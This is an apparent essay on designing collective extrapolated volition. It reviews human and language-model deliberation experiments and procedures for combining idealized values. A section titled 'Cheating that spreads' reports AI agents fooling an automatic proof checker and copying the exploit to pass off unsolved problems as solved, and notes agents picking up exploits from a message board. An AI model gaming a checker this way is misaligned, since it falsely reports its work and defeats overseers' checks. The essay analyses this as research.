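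When the person with the middle view has strong influence, a group can still become more extreme, depending on where its members start. If three people start at 0, 9 and 10, their average is 6.3, but following the middle person moves the group to 9. If they start at 0, 5 and 10, their average is already 5, so following the middle person doesn't change it.

Across all the debates in Buenos Aires, the group's average private rating became more extreme in 41.1%, less extreme in 42.5% and neither in the rest. The shifts toward the middle were larger, at about 1.5 points compared with 1.1, but shifts in the two directions mostly cancelled out, so a debate moved people toward the middle by less than 0.2 points on average.

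Here, private opinions did change after people talked, at least in groups that agreed. For each point higher that the person at one extreme started, the person at the other extreme ended up about a third of a point higher. There was no detectable effect in groups that failed to agree, or in a control experiment in which 98 students rated the cases twice without any discussion, answering questions about the sizes of cities in between. The researchers combined these students into imaginary groups of three to check that people don't simply drift together when they answer twice.

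This result is compatible with the German one, though they seem to conflict, because the two experiments measured different things. Keshmirian and her colleagues tested whether private views became more utilitarian on average, while Navajas and colleagues tested whether one person's final view depended on another's starting view. For example, if Fred moves from 0 to 3 and Steve moves from 10 to 7, they have influenced each other a great deal, but their average is still 5.

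People may also find it hard to predict how much a conversation will bring them together. In *Polarized Moral and Political Discussions* (Niella and Hodges, 2020), pairs tried to agree on how right or wrong something was. Participants who only imagined such conversations expected agreement less often than the real pairs reached it. This is some evidence against replacing a conversation with each person's prediction of how it would go.

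### Like-minded and mixed groups

Who meets whom can have a much larger effect than it did in those groups of three. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) had 63 citizens of Colorado discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. They came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, and talked only with people from their own city. Afterward, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives were more conservative.

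Psychologists call this group polarization: group members move further in the direction they already leaned. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that even anonymous statements of personal opinion became more extreme and more alike, so people aren't just trying to look good to the others. The sample was small and came from two cities in one state, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its exact size.

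A designer who looked only at the overall average could miss this effect. Suppose everyone in one city rates a policy 0.7 and everyone in an equally large city rates it 0.3. People then discuss the policy within their own city, and their ratings move to 0.8 and 0.2. The average is still 0.5, but the gap has grown from 0.4 to 0.6. An AI that acts only where people's wishes cohere would have less to act on after the discussions. It might also mistake the greater agreement within each city for two large bodies of independent support.

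Mixed groups can move the other way. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization* analyzes "America in One Room", an experiment that brought together more than 500 registered voters from across the US. The researchers say some of the results surprised them. Colorado Politics (2026) reports on deliberations that the political scientist James Fishkin describes in a recent book. Support among Republican participants for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%.

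The Colorado groups were like-minded and Fishkin's were mixed, but Fishkin's participants also discussed evidence. Either the evidence or meeting people who disagreed with them could have changed their minds, so the comparison doesn't show that mixed membership alone prevents polarization.

### Information or conversation?

In the immigration example, many of the Republicans worried that undocumented immigrants paid no taxes and might commit crimes. They learned in the discussions that these immigrants do pay sales and Social Security taxes and have low crime rates. If those facts account for most of the change in their views, separate idealization would have reached the same result by giving each person the facts separately, but if people changed their minds because they heard the facts from someone they had come to like, only joint reflection would have reached it.

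In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), the political theorists Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer tried to separate the effects of private reflection from those of group discussion. They followed an Australian citizens' jury, a small panel of ordinary people who hear evidence on a public issue and then discuss it. The jurors' attitudes changed more while they were learning about the issue than during the formal discussion that followed. This suggests that much of the change people credit to deliberation comes from private thought. But the result comes from one jury, and jurors who hear evidence together are not reflecting in isolation. Expecting to defend their views to the others may also have made them think harder.

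*Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas* provides a second comparison, without new evidence about a public issue. In it, 119 people judged dilemmas quickly by intuition, then after time to deliberate alone, and then in group discussion. Deliberating alone lowered the share of utilitarian judgments from 52.9% to 43.7%, and group discussion lowered it further to 37.0%. All the differences were statistically significant.

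Taken at face value, these results mean that neither step can replace the other. Private thought had a large effect before anyone spoke, and discussion then changed the result further. But the same people took part in all three conditions, so some of the second change may have come from considering the dilemmas again. To rule this out, a researcher would have to give one group as much extra time alone as another group spent talking, with the same information for both.

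Both studies are evidence against attributing the whole difference between a first answer and a group's answer to company. People in Fishkin's deliberations and in the audience experiment on factual questions had more time as well as more company. The undiscussed dilemmas in the first German experiment and the 98 students who judged twice are better comparisons, because they show what people do when they just answer again.

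### From ordinary people to idealized ones

Most of these conversations lasted minutes, and none lasted longer than a few days. A small shift might fade, as the utilitarian shift did within one session in Germany, or it might grow with each new conversation. Nobody has measured which happens over fifty years. The experiments do show that, for ordinary people, combining judgments before a conversation can give a different answer from combining them afterward, even when the conversation is this short. A designer who assumes that the order won't matter needs a reason to think that idealization would remove the difference.

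There is such a reason for some of the effects. If people go along with a group rating they don't believe in, an AI can avoid the problem by consulting each person's private values after the conversation. If a discussion works by correcting a false belief about taxes, an AI can correct that belief under either procedure. Overconfidence is also a mistake by most people's own standards, and someone who knew that several similar estimates came from copying would not treat them as independent evidence.

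The influence of the middle person is harder to classify. Idealized people might still listen more readily to someone whose view is close to theirs, and that need not be irrational. The effect of who meets whom is also hard to classify, because liberals who talk only to liberals hear more good arguments for liberal views, and each of those arguments could be sound.

The experiments differ most from idealization in their starting point. In both the German and the Buenos Aires studies, adults with settled values judged each case alone before they talked. They may have felt committed to the ratings they had already written down, which would make conversation seem less influential than it is. "Had grown up farther together" refers to people who form their views in one another's company, perhaps from childhood. Two minutes of debate between strangers who already disagree provide very little evidence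 about how views would form in those conditions.

Moral questions also have no agreed answer against which to score either order. If the average of several discussions is closer to the height of the Eiffel Tower, the procedure has done better, but if a group is more willing than its members to excuse the journalist, a utilitarian may see an improvement and someone else a moral lapse. Agreement can't serve as the score, because the students in Zurich agreed more after seeing one another's estimates but were hardly more accurate, and members of the like-minded groups in Colorado agreed more with one another after talking, while the groups moved in opposite directions.

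Some of the reasons behind the results on factual estimates don't carry over to values, even if there are moral truths to find. For example, centralized influence can improve estimates because it sometimes keeps one absurdly high guess from dominating the average. That advantage mostly disappears when people give ratings from 0 to 10, because nobody can give an absurdly high one. It might return if people had to say how many chickens matter as much as one human, since their answers could differ by factors of thousands.

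A real person can also have a first conversation about a question only once. Researchers can put different people in different groups, but they can't put the same person in a hundred groups for that first conversation and compare the views he forms. Human experiments can therefore show that other people influence a person's judgments, but not how much of the spread in one person's idealized values would come from whom he happened to talk with.

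## AI systems that deliberate alone and together

Researchers can restart a language model from the same saved state as many times as they like, so they can ask it a question alone and then ask it the same question in a group, with nothing carried over. They can't do this with a person, who would remember the first conversation. Models are also worth studying for a practical reason. If anyone ever computes what people would want after long reflection, a language model may well do the simulating, and any odd effect that conversation has on the model would then end up in people's idealized values.

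### Moral dilemmas alone and with a copy

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian and colleagues gave dilemmas like those in the German experiments to six models: Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, QwQ, Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1. Working alone, a model wrote an argument and rated a harmful act from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds and tried to agree. Each copy then gave a final rating, which the prompt described as private.

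The odds of a higher rating were about 36% greater for groups than for single models, close to the 45% in the first German experiment. The shift appeared when somebody had to harm a victim directly, as when a doctor considers poisoning a patient who plans to infect other people. In such cases, Keshmirian and colleagues found that the odds nearly doubled. When the doctor only had to press a hospital override that would end the patient's life, groups and single models didn't differ significantly. Gemma 3 shifted the most. GPT-4.1 shifted the least, and only in groups of at least three.

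One transcript shows how a shift can build up. In the dilemma under discussion, an enemy doctor will perform lethal experiments on both of a parent's children unless the parent hands over one of them. The first copy rates handing over a child at 2, and the second copy rates it at 3. The next ratings are 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 and 6, and they stay at 6 until the discussion ends. In its private reflection, the first copy raises its rating to 7. During the discussion, the second copy suggests that the choice shows "moral resilience", and much of what follows repeats this idea and praises the previous message.

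DeGroot's repeated averaging can't produce this result, because any average of 2 and 3 lies between them. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that deliberation in some model families ends outside the range of the starting views. Influence weights can't describe such a conversation, because no weighted average of the starting views equals the final one. When two copies of one model deliberate, a likely cause of the shift is how that model behaves in conversation.

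Two copies also have the same knowledge, so one can't change its view because the other taught it a fact, as Fred might after talking to Steve. They can still come up with different arguments, because a model's output is partly random. But the experiment comes closer than most human studies to separating the effect of conversation from the effect of new information, and it gives little reason to regard the shift as an improvement.

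For the German participants, the shift disappeared when they judged alone again. The models' private ratings aren't comparable, because the prompt for them includes the whole discussion. Deleting the discussion from the prompt would remove the arguments along with the social pressure. A designer who simulates people with language models therefore can't remove group pressure just by asking each simulated person in private.

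The shift is better established than its cause. In a test on people, groups were more sensitive to consequences, but Keshmirian and colleagues found no single pattern across models. Their descriptions also changed between versions. The July 2025 text describes GPT-4.1 as more willing in groups to break a rule when the gain is large, while a later poster describes it as more impartial.

The poster also reports that pairs of the same model again became more approving of harm, while pairs of different models became less approving. The researchers then told some agents to reason from moral duties and others to reason from consequences. Two duty-based agents moved toward the utilitarian answer, while mixed pairs moved away from it. Longer discussion can't explain this by itself, since it would have to push pairs in opposite directions. Group polarization doesn't explain it either, because it should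 have made two duty-based agents favor duties more strongly.

Debate can also improve answers. *Gradual Vigilance and Interval Communication* (2024) reports that agents in a structured debate consistently scored higher than single agents on tests of how useful and harmless their answers were. Those tests have a standard for scoring answers, unlike the dilemma about the doctor.

### Answering at once or in turn

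The order in which models speak can matter as much as who takes part. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025), GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated 1,000 disputed posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. Each debate lasted up to four rounds. The models either answered simultaneously and then read each other's answers, or took turns, so that later speakers had read the earlier verdicts. Their instructions were to look for the correct verdict and not to change theirs just to reach agreement.

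| | Debates in which it changed its first verdict, answering at once | Effect of one verdict already given in the round on the odds of choosing the same one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6–3.1% | 9.2 times |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28–34% | 1.03 times |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33–41% | 5.2 times |

GPT-4.1 was by far the least likely model to change its answer when all the models answered at once, and the most likely to go along with the others when they took turns. It agreed with Claude in the first round on 66% of posts when they answered at once, nearly 90% when Claude answered first, and about 40% when GPT-4.1 answered first.

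In DeGroot's model, stubborn people gain influence, and the weight each person gives to others' views stays fixed. In these debates, the weights depend on the format. A designer who used GPT-4.1's stubbornness in simultaneous debates to predict a debate in turns would get the wrong answer. The same could happen with simulated people, so whoever arranges their conversation could change the outcome without changing anybody's values or arguments.

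Changing the instructions gave only partial control over the models' behavior. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models to value consensus as much as correctness, all three changed their verdicts more often, but they didn't reach consensus more often. GPT-4.1 still changed its verdict least. In additional debates, the small Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict more than any other model and also failed most often to reach agreement. Models that readily change their verdicts can still fail to agree if they keep switching to different ones.

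When two models started with different verdicts and came to agree, their reasons also became more similar. The overlap between the values they cited rose by 30–60%, compared with 6–17% when they failed to agree. Claude and Gemini often took up GPT-4.1's appeals to personal liberty. These appeals may have persuaded them, but a model that switches verdicts also has to justify the new one, and it could simply reuse the justification its opponent just gave. The researchers ran each debate only once, and they note that newer models that reason before answering have already overtaken these three.

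### Groups of different sizes

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied a game that involves no moral argument. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words and score points if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and after many rounds the whole population usually settles on one word. Each population consisted of copies of a single model: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 or QwQ-32B.

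The word a population agreed on often didn't reflect what its agents preferred alone. Given the pair "straight" and "gay", a single Llama agent favored "straight", but populations of six or more tended toward "gay". For "her" and "his", individual agents from all four models had nearly identical preferences, yet QwQ and Phi populations settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his".

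Larger populations were also more predictable. Beyond a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. An AI that repeated such a simulation to estimate spread would find none, and might conclude that the group firmly wanted that word, even though its members had started out preferring the other one. The agents were choosing words and were rewarded just for matching, so moral debate may work differently. But a simulated society would have conventions too, and some of its members' values would probably depend on them.

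### Cheating that spreads

Yudkowsky hoped that modelling people together would include the social forces that make them nicer. A Google DeepMind study from September 2026 is a rather discouraging test of that hope, at least for AI agents. In the study, 100 agents worked on mathematical problems and shared their accepted proofs in a library. According to tbreak, a technology site, they had solved 37 problems honestly when one agent found a way to fool the automatic checker. The trick spread through the library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to pass off the remaining 34 problems as solved.

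Suppose that one of 20 agents cheats when working alone. If we ask the agents separately, 19 answer honestly and one doesn't, so a majority vote favors honesty. If the same agents start out the same way, but the other 19 first see the cheat succeed and ten of them copy it, then 11 of the 20 cheat and the vote favors cheating.

The agents' values may not have changed. They may only have learned what the grader would accept, which is the kind of information that separate idealization allows. The DeepMind case can't rule this out, because the fake proofs did get past the grader. A better test would show agents a cheat that the grader rejects. Agents that are only learning what the grader accepts should avoid it, while agents that take it as an example of how to behave might still copy it.

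When some agents cheat, others can object. According to tbreak, about 24% of the DeepMind agents acted as whistleblowers, auditing the fake proofs, warning others and proposing stricter checks. That is more than the 14% that cheated, as reported in The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

The objectors lost because the library automatically added every accepted proof and the objectors had no tools to remove one. Agents looking for good techniques therefore kept finding fraudulent proofs. The same mixture of agents might have recovered if they could have quarantined suspicious proofs, so the rules about what spreads may matter as much as how many agents are honest.

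Observational cases can exaggerate such influence. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that picked up exploits from a message board. It points out that the agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have helped them justify something they were already doing.

This evidence counts against assuming that contact improves everyone by default, especially if AI agents play the people. A colleague's successful fraud might make a simulated Fred dishonest because of how the model responds to examples, even if the real Fred would have reported it. But the evidence doesn't show that people would become worse if they grew up farther together. Agents trained to finish tasks have a strong incentive to cheat, and these agents didn't have fifty years in which they might come to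 regret it. Yudkowsky would also let the process leave out influences that people don't want to count, which might include the colleague's fraud.

### A machine that drafts group statements

Language models can also help real people deliberate. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes a system called the Habermas Machine. Participants write their opinions on a political or social question. The system drafts a statement that the group might endorse, the participants criticize it, and the system revises it. Tessler and colleagues trained the system on successive rounds of human responses to maximize the group's approval.

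Individual views remain separate while people write their opinions and criticisms. Aggregation begins when the system combines those texts into one statement. Participants can then object to the statement or change their minds, so the procedure alternates between aggregation and reflection. Because participants influence one another mainly through the statement, charm and a loud voice matter less, though someone who writes a persuasive opinion may still affect the result more than others.

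The experiments involved 5,734 people. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* reports that participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases. Groups disagreed less after the mediated discussion, but not after simply sharing opinions. A citizens' assembly whose members reflected the country's demographics gave similar results.

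There is no clear evidence that an AI mediator protects dissent better than a person would. According to the paper's abstract, as quoted in a blog on Habermas and Rawls, the system prominently included dissenting voices. But according to the Harvard summary, the system's statements presented only the majority's position significantly better than human mediators' statements did, not the minority's.

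The system also falls short of what Habermas asked for, because he wanted people to agree for reasons that convinced them, while the system is designed to produce statements they approve of. A vague statement can win approval because everyone can read their own view into it. The system's statements don't seem to have won approval this way, since Tessler and colleagues found that participants rated them as clearer and more informative. Participants also often changed their own views after the discussion. As in the German experiments, a designer would therefore have to choose whether to take the final statement or the members' new private views as the group's answer.

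A follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, explains that such a tool could be useful because focus groups are too small to be representative, polls leave no room for discussion, and citizens' assemblies take a lot of time. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. This criticism matters for "grown up farther together" because people who communicate only through drafts may reach agreement without becoming fond of one another. They may not need fondness to agree on a statement about taxes, but it may be part of how people come to care about strangers.

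### Simulated citizens

Jan Leike, then a leader of alignment research at OpenAI, proposed going further and simulating the participants. The subtitle of his *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023) refers to building toward coherent extrapolated volition with language models. He had in mind questions such as what a chatbot should say about abortion and, later, which drugs an AI should approve. Randomly selected citizens can deliberate well on such questions, but assembling them for each one would be slow and expensive. Leike suggested recording a limited number of real deliberations, training a model on them, and having it simulate what a group of citizens would conclude about new questions. He presented this as an idea for discussion, not as OpenAI's plan.

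This design stops keeping each person's views separate much earlier than the Habermas Machine does. Real citizens speak for themselves only in the recordings. Training then combines what many people said into a single model, which can simulate a plausible citizen but not any particular one. The simulated citizens deliberate, and some rule turns their views into a verdict. If the verdict misrepresents Ana, she can't correct it as she could correct a draft from the Habermas Machine, because none of the simulated citizens is Ana. The simulated citizens are also only slightly idealized, since the recordings capture days of discussion at most.

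Unlike the organizers of a human assembly, a developer could run the same simulated citizens through a hundred conversations, changing only who speaks first. The developer could then keep the speaking order fixed and change the citizens. The first test would measure how much of the variation in conclusions comes from the conversation, and the second how much comes from the selection of people. If 55 of the 100 conversations favored a drug and 45 opposed it, the AI should report a divided result, even if the citizens in each conversation reached agreement.

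Such tests are useful only if the simulated citizens differ from one another as real ones do. *Can LLMs deliberate?* ran 1,980 discussions among five agents on 12 topics from citizens' assemblies, using 11 model configurations. On a standard measure of discourse quality, the models scored 2.94 and people 2.98, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the models' discussions had far less diversity of perspectives, at 6.5 compared with 18.8 for people. Human deliberation brought views closer together, while the models showed the reverse pattern. A reader of the transcripts could easily be impressed by the courtesy and the arguments and not notice that most of the disagreement was missing. Training models on recordings of real citizens, as Leike proposes, might restore some of it.

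Others object to the purpose of the design. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues that language models should stay out of formal democratic decisions, though they could help people inform themselves and hold leaders to account. This objection would apply even if the simulation were perfect, because if citizens have a right to take part in a decision, predicting their vote doesn't satisfy that right. Leike's proposal is easier to defend for settling how a chatbot should answer than for approving drugs, since the present alternative for chatbots is often a company's own judgment.

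*AI and democratic publics* notes that AI companies have since funded research on deliberation with real people and on choosing participants by lottery. It also discusses Hélène Landemore's suggestion that AI could help a large share of the population take part in rolling assemblies. Such assemblies would preserve people's ability to object, but could deliberate only as fast and as long as living people can.

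### Agreement among copies

A hundred copies of a model don't provide a hundred independent pieces of evidence. If a model calls an act acceptable in 90% of its runs, about 90 of the 100 copies will approve of it. That agreement measures how consistently the model answers. It doesn't show that 90% of people would approve, or that the act is right. Discussion among the copies may raise the number who approve to 100, as it did for words in the naming game, without adding any evidence.

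Developers can make copies of a model differ by assigning them characters. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues varied their agents' age, gender, country, social class, ideology and personality across 131 moral cases, and found that these traits affected both the initial views and the outcomes of debates. But every character is one model's idea of what such a person would think. If the model is wrong about elderly farmers, a thousand simulated farmers will share the mistake. In *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules*, Feng, Ding and colleagues argue that a single model underrepresents diverse populations and that further training can't easily fix this, so they recommend combining several models.

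Models from different companies disagree. Before any debate, GPT-4.1 cleared the Reddit poster of blame in 79–85% of cases, while Claude and Gemini did so in only 51–56%. A town simulated with GPT-4.1 might therefore be more forgiving than the same town simulated with Gemini. A designer could run both and treat the difference as uncertainty about the townspeople's views. The comparison would reveal errors peculiar to one company's model, but not errors that all the models learned from the same books and websites.

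## Mixed procedures and how to choose

A designer who doesn't know which procedure is best might start with one that people can later change. Yudkowsky uses this idea to explain why the AI should begin with what humankind wants as a whole instead of granting each individual's wish. If most idealized people would rather run their own lives without interference, a collective process can rearrange itself to let them. He thinks an individual process can't make the opposite change, because nobody inside it can rewrite the rules about who counts as an individual and how people may affect one another. He calls this "a one-way hatch". *Collective Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004), a mailing-list message, describes the AI as a process that defines itself as an approximation to the collective volition, so a change in what people collectively want would also change the AI's rules.

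He calls a process individual only if it involves no aggregation at all. Separate idealization ends in aggregation, so it is collective in his sense, and people could use its result to order a new round of reflection together. The argument therefore doesn't directly favor either separate idealization or joint reflection. But for any procedure, designers can ask which changes people could still make later.

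### The libertarian objection

In the 2004 paper, Christian Rovner objects that CEV could coerce people, because a majority of idealized people could overrule a minority even about the minority's own lives. Yudkowsky replies that an AI can learn about inalienable rights only from the people who believe in them, and asks whether Rovner would want a small minority's idea of such a right to have power over everyone else. Rovner answers that the minority should have power only over themselves. Yudkowsky points out that programmers who built in such a rule would already be choosing an individual process for everyone. He says that if libertarians don't impose their will on others, they shouldn't impose libertarianism on humankind.

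This reply treats a ban on coercion as coercion. A rule that stops Steve from running Fred's life limits Steve but leaves him in charge of his own life, whereas a majority vote may leave Fred in charge of nothing. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagines a slave whose master hands his power over the slave to 10,000 people, who vote on how much of the slave's wages to take and what to forbid. Eventually they let the slave vote too, but that vote matters only if the others are exactly tied. Nozick asks at what point the slave stopped being a slave.

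Yudkowsky concedes that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a process that permits coercion, even after taking reversibility into account. He once wanted to rule out even the smallest touch without consent, but he came to suspect that this would destroy much of human nature, and he is no longer sure. He would also support an individual process if people could go from it to a collective one but not back. So his case for a collective process depends on which change is harder to make.

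### Which change is harder?

Nozick describes the reverse difficulty, in which individuals form a collective through voluntary steps. Everyone starts as the sole owner of themselves. Some people raise money by selling shares in particular rights over themselves, such as the right to decide what they wear or which drugs they take. Trading continues until each person owns exactly one share in every right over everybody. From then on, a single shareholders' meeting decides everything.

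A few young people then refuse to join. The shareholders let them leave, but no settlement on Mars has survived more than six months. When the young people ask to buy land nearby and live as they wish, the shareholders read the founding rules as forbidding secession. They also fear that others would follow, leaving behind only those least able to fend for themselves.

A collective that can release a minority may still not want to, although the story is satire and idealized people might behave better. Yudkowsky, for example, worries that 80% of people might disenfranchise the other 20%. He also guesses that humanity might adopt a bill of rights that binds every later system forever, even if people change their minds. A collective process can therefore close off options permanently, just as an individual one can.

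Forming a collective by consent is easy only if not everyone has to join. Suppose each of eight billion people has a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, independently of the others. On average eight people will refuse, and the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 3,000. The rest can go ahead without those who refuse, unless the plan depends on them.

Consent also can't change the rules for people who don't give it. Suppose the programmers give every infant a private world, and all the adults later decide that this was a terrible mistake. The adults can pool only what belongs to them, which doesn't include the infants' worlds. Yudkowsky worries about this kind of error, and Nozick's story doesn't resolve that worry.

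A designer could add an amendment rule to an individual process, for example by letting 95% of idealized people change how it works. The process would then be partly collective, and its effects would depend on how large a majority the rule requires. Suppose 75% of people would vote to release a minority that wants to govern itself. They could do so if the threshold were two thirds, but not if it were 80%. The lower threshold would also let a 75% majority silence the same minority.

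Yudkowsky faced this problem when he revised his rules about coherence. He feared that requiring compromise would make it too hard to improve on the programmers' first attempt, since people would have to compromise even on how to stop compromising. So he wanted a side that won by a large enough margin to be able to rewrite the whole process. This makes bad rules easier to replace, but it also gives a large majority more power over everyone else.

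For reflection, as opposed to political power, starting alone seems safer. Fred can think by himself and join a conversation later, but once he has talked with Steve, he can't find out what he would have thought if they hadn't talked. An AI could save a copy of Fred from before the conversation and run it again, but Steve would already have influenced the Fred who decides whether to use that copy. Starting alone also has a drawback, because people may become too different to listen to one another when they meet.

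### Alone, together and alone again

The Delphi method is an established way of mixing private and shared judgment. According to Khodyakov (2023), the RAND Corporation developed it in the early 1950s to get a reliable consensus from experts, often as a substitute for missing evidence. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, describes a typical exercise, usually on paper:

1. Everyone privately estimates some quantity, such as the year when a technology will arrive.
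2. The organizers send everyone the median and the range that contains the middle half of the answers, and people revise their estimates.
3. People whose answers are far from the median explain why. The organizers summarize these reasons and collect counterarguments.
4. Everyone reads the arguments and answers privately again. The median of the last answers is the group's answer.

Participants don't have to agree, and their opinions normally still differ at the end. The method keeps them anonymous because, in the studies Dalkey cites, whoever talked most tended to sway the group, and influence was not significantly related to competence. A charming missionary would therefore have less of an advantage than in an ordinary conversation.

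Dalkey (1968) reports in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that opinions usually converge strongly over the rounds. Dalkey also reports an earlier experiment, which suggests that answering the same question again can produce convergence even when people have no chance to persuade one another. In that experiment, 23 people answered 20 factual questions with feedback, while 11 others simply answered the same questions twice. The two groups converged about equally on all but two questions, and those without feedback were just as accurate. Feedback still had some effect. The middle half of the second answers fell within the range of the first on all 20 questions with feedback, but on only 13 without it.

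Dalkey also compared questionnaires with face-to-face discussion among ten graduate students. He expected discussion to do better, but the questionnaires were, if anything, slightly more accurate. He concluded that the median of the students' private guesses before the discussion would have beaten the consensus they reached by talking. Navajas and colleagues later found the opposite with a live audience, so Dalkey's result from ten students is not conclusive. Dalkey's questionnaire answers were more accurate in the second round than in the fourth, so extra rounds don't always improve accuracy.

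Those questions had known answers. When nobody can check the answer, Dalkey says, all we know is that opinions converge. This is a serious limitation for values, because feedback can push people toward the majority. In the example of the three views about animals, people are at 0.95, 0.2 and 0.2 after reflecting alone. Suppose the AI tells them that the median is 0.2, and the first person moves two thirds of the way there, to 0.45. If that person then reflects alone again, they move down to about 0.23. Without the feedback, they would have moved up to about 0.98. Hearing the median reversed the direction of their reflection, although nobody gave them a reason to care less about animals.

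A designer could avoid this by sending people the arguments without the numbers. Making everyone explain their views would also help, because asking only the outliers puts the burden of justification on the minority. But anonymous summaries still lose some of what people learn from one another, as when a former slave's testimony reaches Fred as an unsigned paragraph.

### Several separate groups

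The AI could also divide people into groups, let each group reflect together, and then combine the results. One persuasive person could then sway only one group, and people would still benefit from talking to each other. The AI could place copies of Fred in 100 different groups. If 95 of the copies come to want the old theater kept, his group hardly affects his view. If only 50 do, his view depends largely on whom he met, and the AI should record a wide spread of views for him.

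The AI still needs a rule for choosing the groups. Suppose Fred comes to prefer a solitary life in 80% of the histories where he lives in a village and 30% of those where he lives in a city. If half the simulated histories take place in villages, he prefers solitude in 55% of all the histories. If only a fifth do, he prefers it in 40%. The AI would report a different majority among Fred's possible selves even though nothing about Fred has changed.

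Goertzel (2005), in *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, discusses a similar case for all of humanity. Suppose growing minds tend to end up in one of a few stable states, depending partly on their environment. The AI could choose the state that most people reach, averaged over all plausible environments, but Goertzel isn't comfortable with that. It could instead divide the universe among the states in proportion to how likely people are to reach them. He recognizes that people in all of those states might prefer something else, such as living together under a compromise.

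Separate groups also miss some arguments. If only one group includes a person with an unusual insight, the others never hear it. The AI could later share the best arguments between groups, but the groups would then be less independent, and someone would have to decide which arguments are best.

### Choosing one's own company

Letting each idealized person choose whom to listen to would respect their wishes more directly. Fred could avoid the preacher, and Steve could spend fifty years studying with him. Nozick proposes a similar framework for real societies, in which people can form communities with whatever internal rules they like and nobody has to join one. He notes that a community may impose much stricter rules than a state may, because its members chose to join.

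People don't always choose company that would improve them. A slaveholder may prefer to talk with other slaveholders, and letting people choose their company freely can produce the same kind of like-minded groups that became more extreme in Colorado. A person who chooses to listen to nobody could also shape the whole group's values if many people choose to listen to them.

The AI also has to decide which version of Fred chooses. Present Fred hasn't learned what the available people have to teach. If the AI idealizes him alone first, it relies on a man who has spent years in a padded cell. If it idealizes him in company, it has already chosen the company. Suppose Fred would want to stay with whichever group he had spent a year with, Ana's friends or Steve's. Either choice would be stable, so asking him repeatedly would only confirm the group the AI picked first. Yudkowsky makes the general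 point that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", because even asking what people want requires a procedure that already works fairly well.

Telling Fred about both possible futures would help. He might decide that he doesn't want his values to depend on which group he happens to meet first, and then spend time with both. But he would still have to meet one first, and someone else would have to choose how the AI describes each group to him. A designer can't avoid making some choices for Fred, but can make them matter less by starting many copies of him in different places and seeing whether they later choose similar company.

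Leaving is also harder than never joining. Nozick observes that a person who has settled in a community can't easily move away when its character changes. He suggests that people could agree in advance on compensation in case the community departs from the rules they accepted. In a simulation, the AI could offer something similar by promising to consult an earlier version of Fred if his circle turns into one he would never have joined.

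### Showing people the result

In the procedures above, real people have no further part once the AI has read their values. Goertzel proposes involving them repeatedly. People build a machine that estimates humanity's collective volition, study the result, and change in response to what they learn. They then build another machine to extrapolate the people they have become, and so on. If successive results largely agree for several rounds, people can have some confidence in them. Goertzel likes this procedure because it keeps humanity directly involved in deciding its own fate.

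Successive rounds could still agree only because people trust the machine and adopt whatever values it predicts, which the next machine then finds in them. Suppose the first machine wrongly reports that 70% of idealized people would abolish private property. If enough people defer to it, the second will report something similar, and the error will seem to be confirmed. To test for this, the researchers could give a few communities a deliberately altered report. If the altered values turn up in those communities' next extrapolation, people are following the machine. This test would involve lying to people about their own idealized values, so it may be acceptable only in a simulation, and perhaps not even there.

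Yudkowsky has a different reason for keeping the AI's reasoning from people. He thinks humanity should invent its own philosophies, because people who keep asking their idealized selves for answers may eventually have no other way of answering. Their extrapolated selves could then only answer that they would ask again. On this view, Goertzel's procedure could damage what it measures. But keeping the result from people also prevents them from objecting to it.

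### Checking a finished procedure

Designers can test any of these procedures before an AI acts on the result:

| Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Run small cases in both orders | The orders disagree and nobody can explain why, or both give an answer known to be wrong |
| Change who speaks first | The conclusion follows the first speaker |
| Compute influence weights | A few people have most of the influence without having better reasons |
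| Ask for private judgments after the group agrees | People don't privately hold the view they agreed on |
| Change how many people start with a minority view | The same arguments succeed when many people make them and fail when few do |

Some small cases have undisputed answers. Any procedure meant to correct beliefs should choose the box with the diamond and refuse the duel. In the angling case, the two orders disagree and neither is obviously wrong, so the test is whether the designers can identify the step that causes the disagreement and defend their choice.

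The speaking-order test needs many repetitions. If the theater survives in 70 of 100 conversations when Fred speaks first and in 40 of 100 when Steve does, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only ten conversations for each order, a difference of seven to four easily could be.

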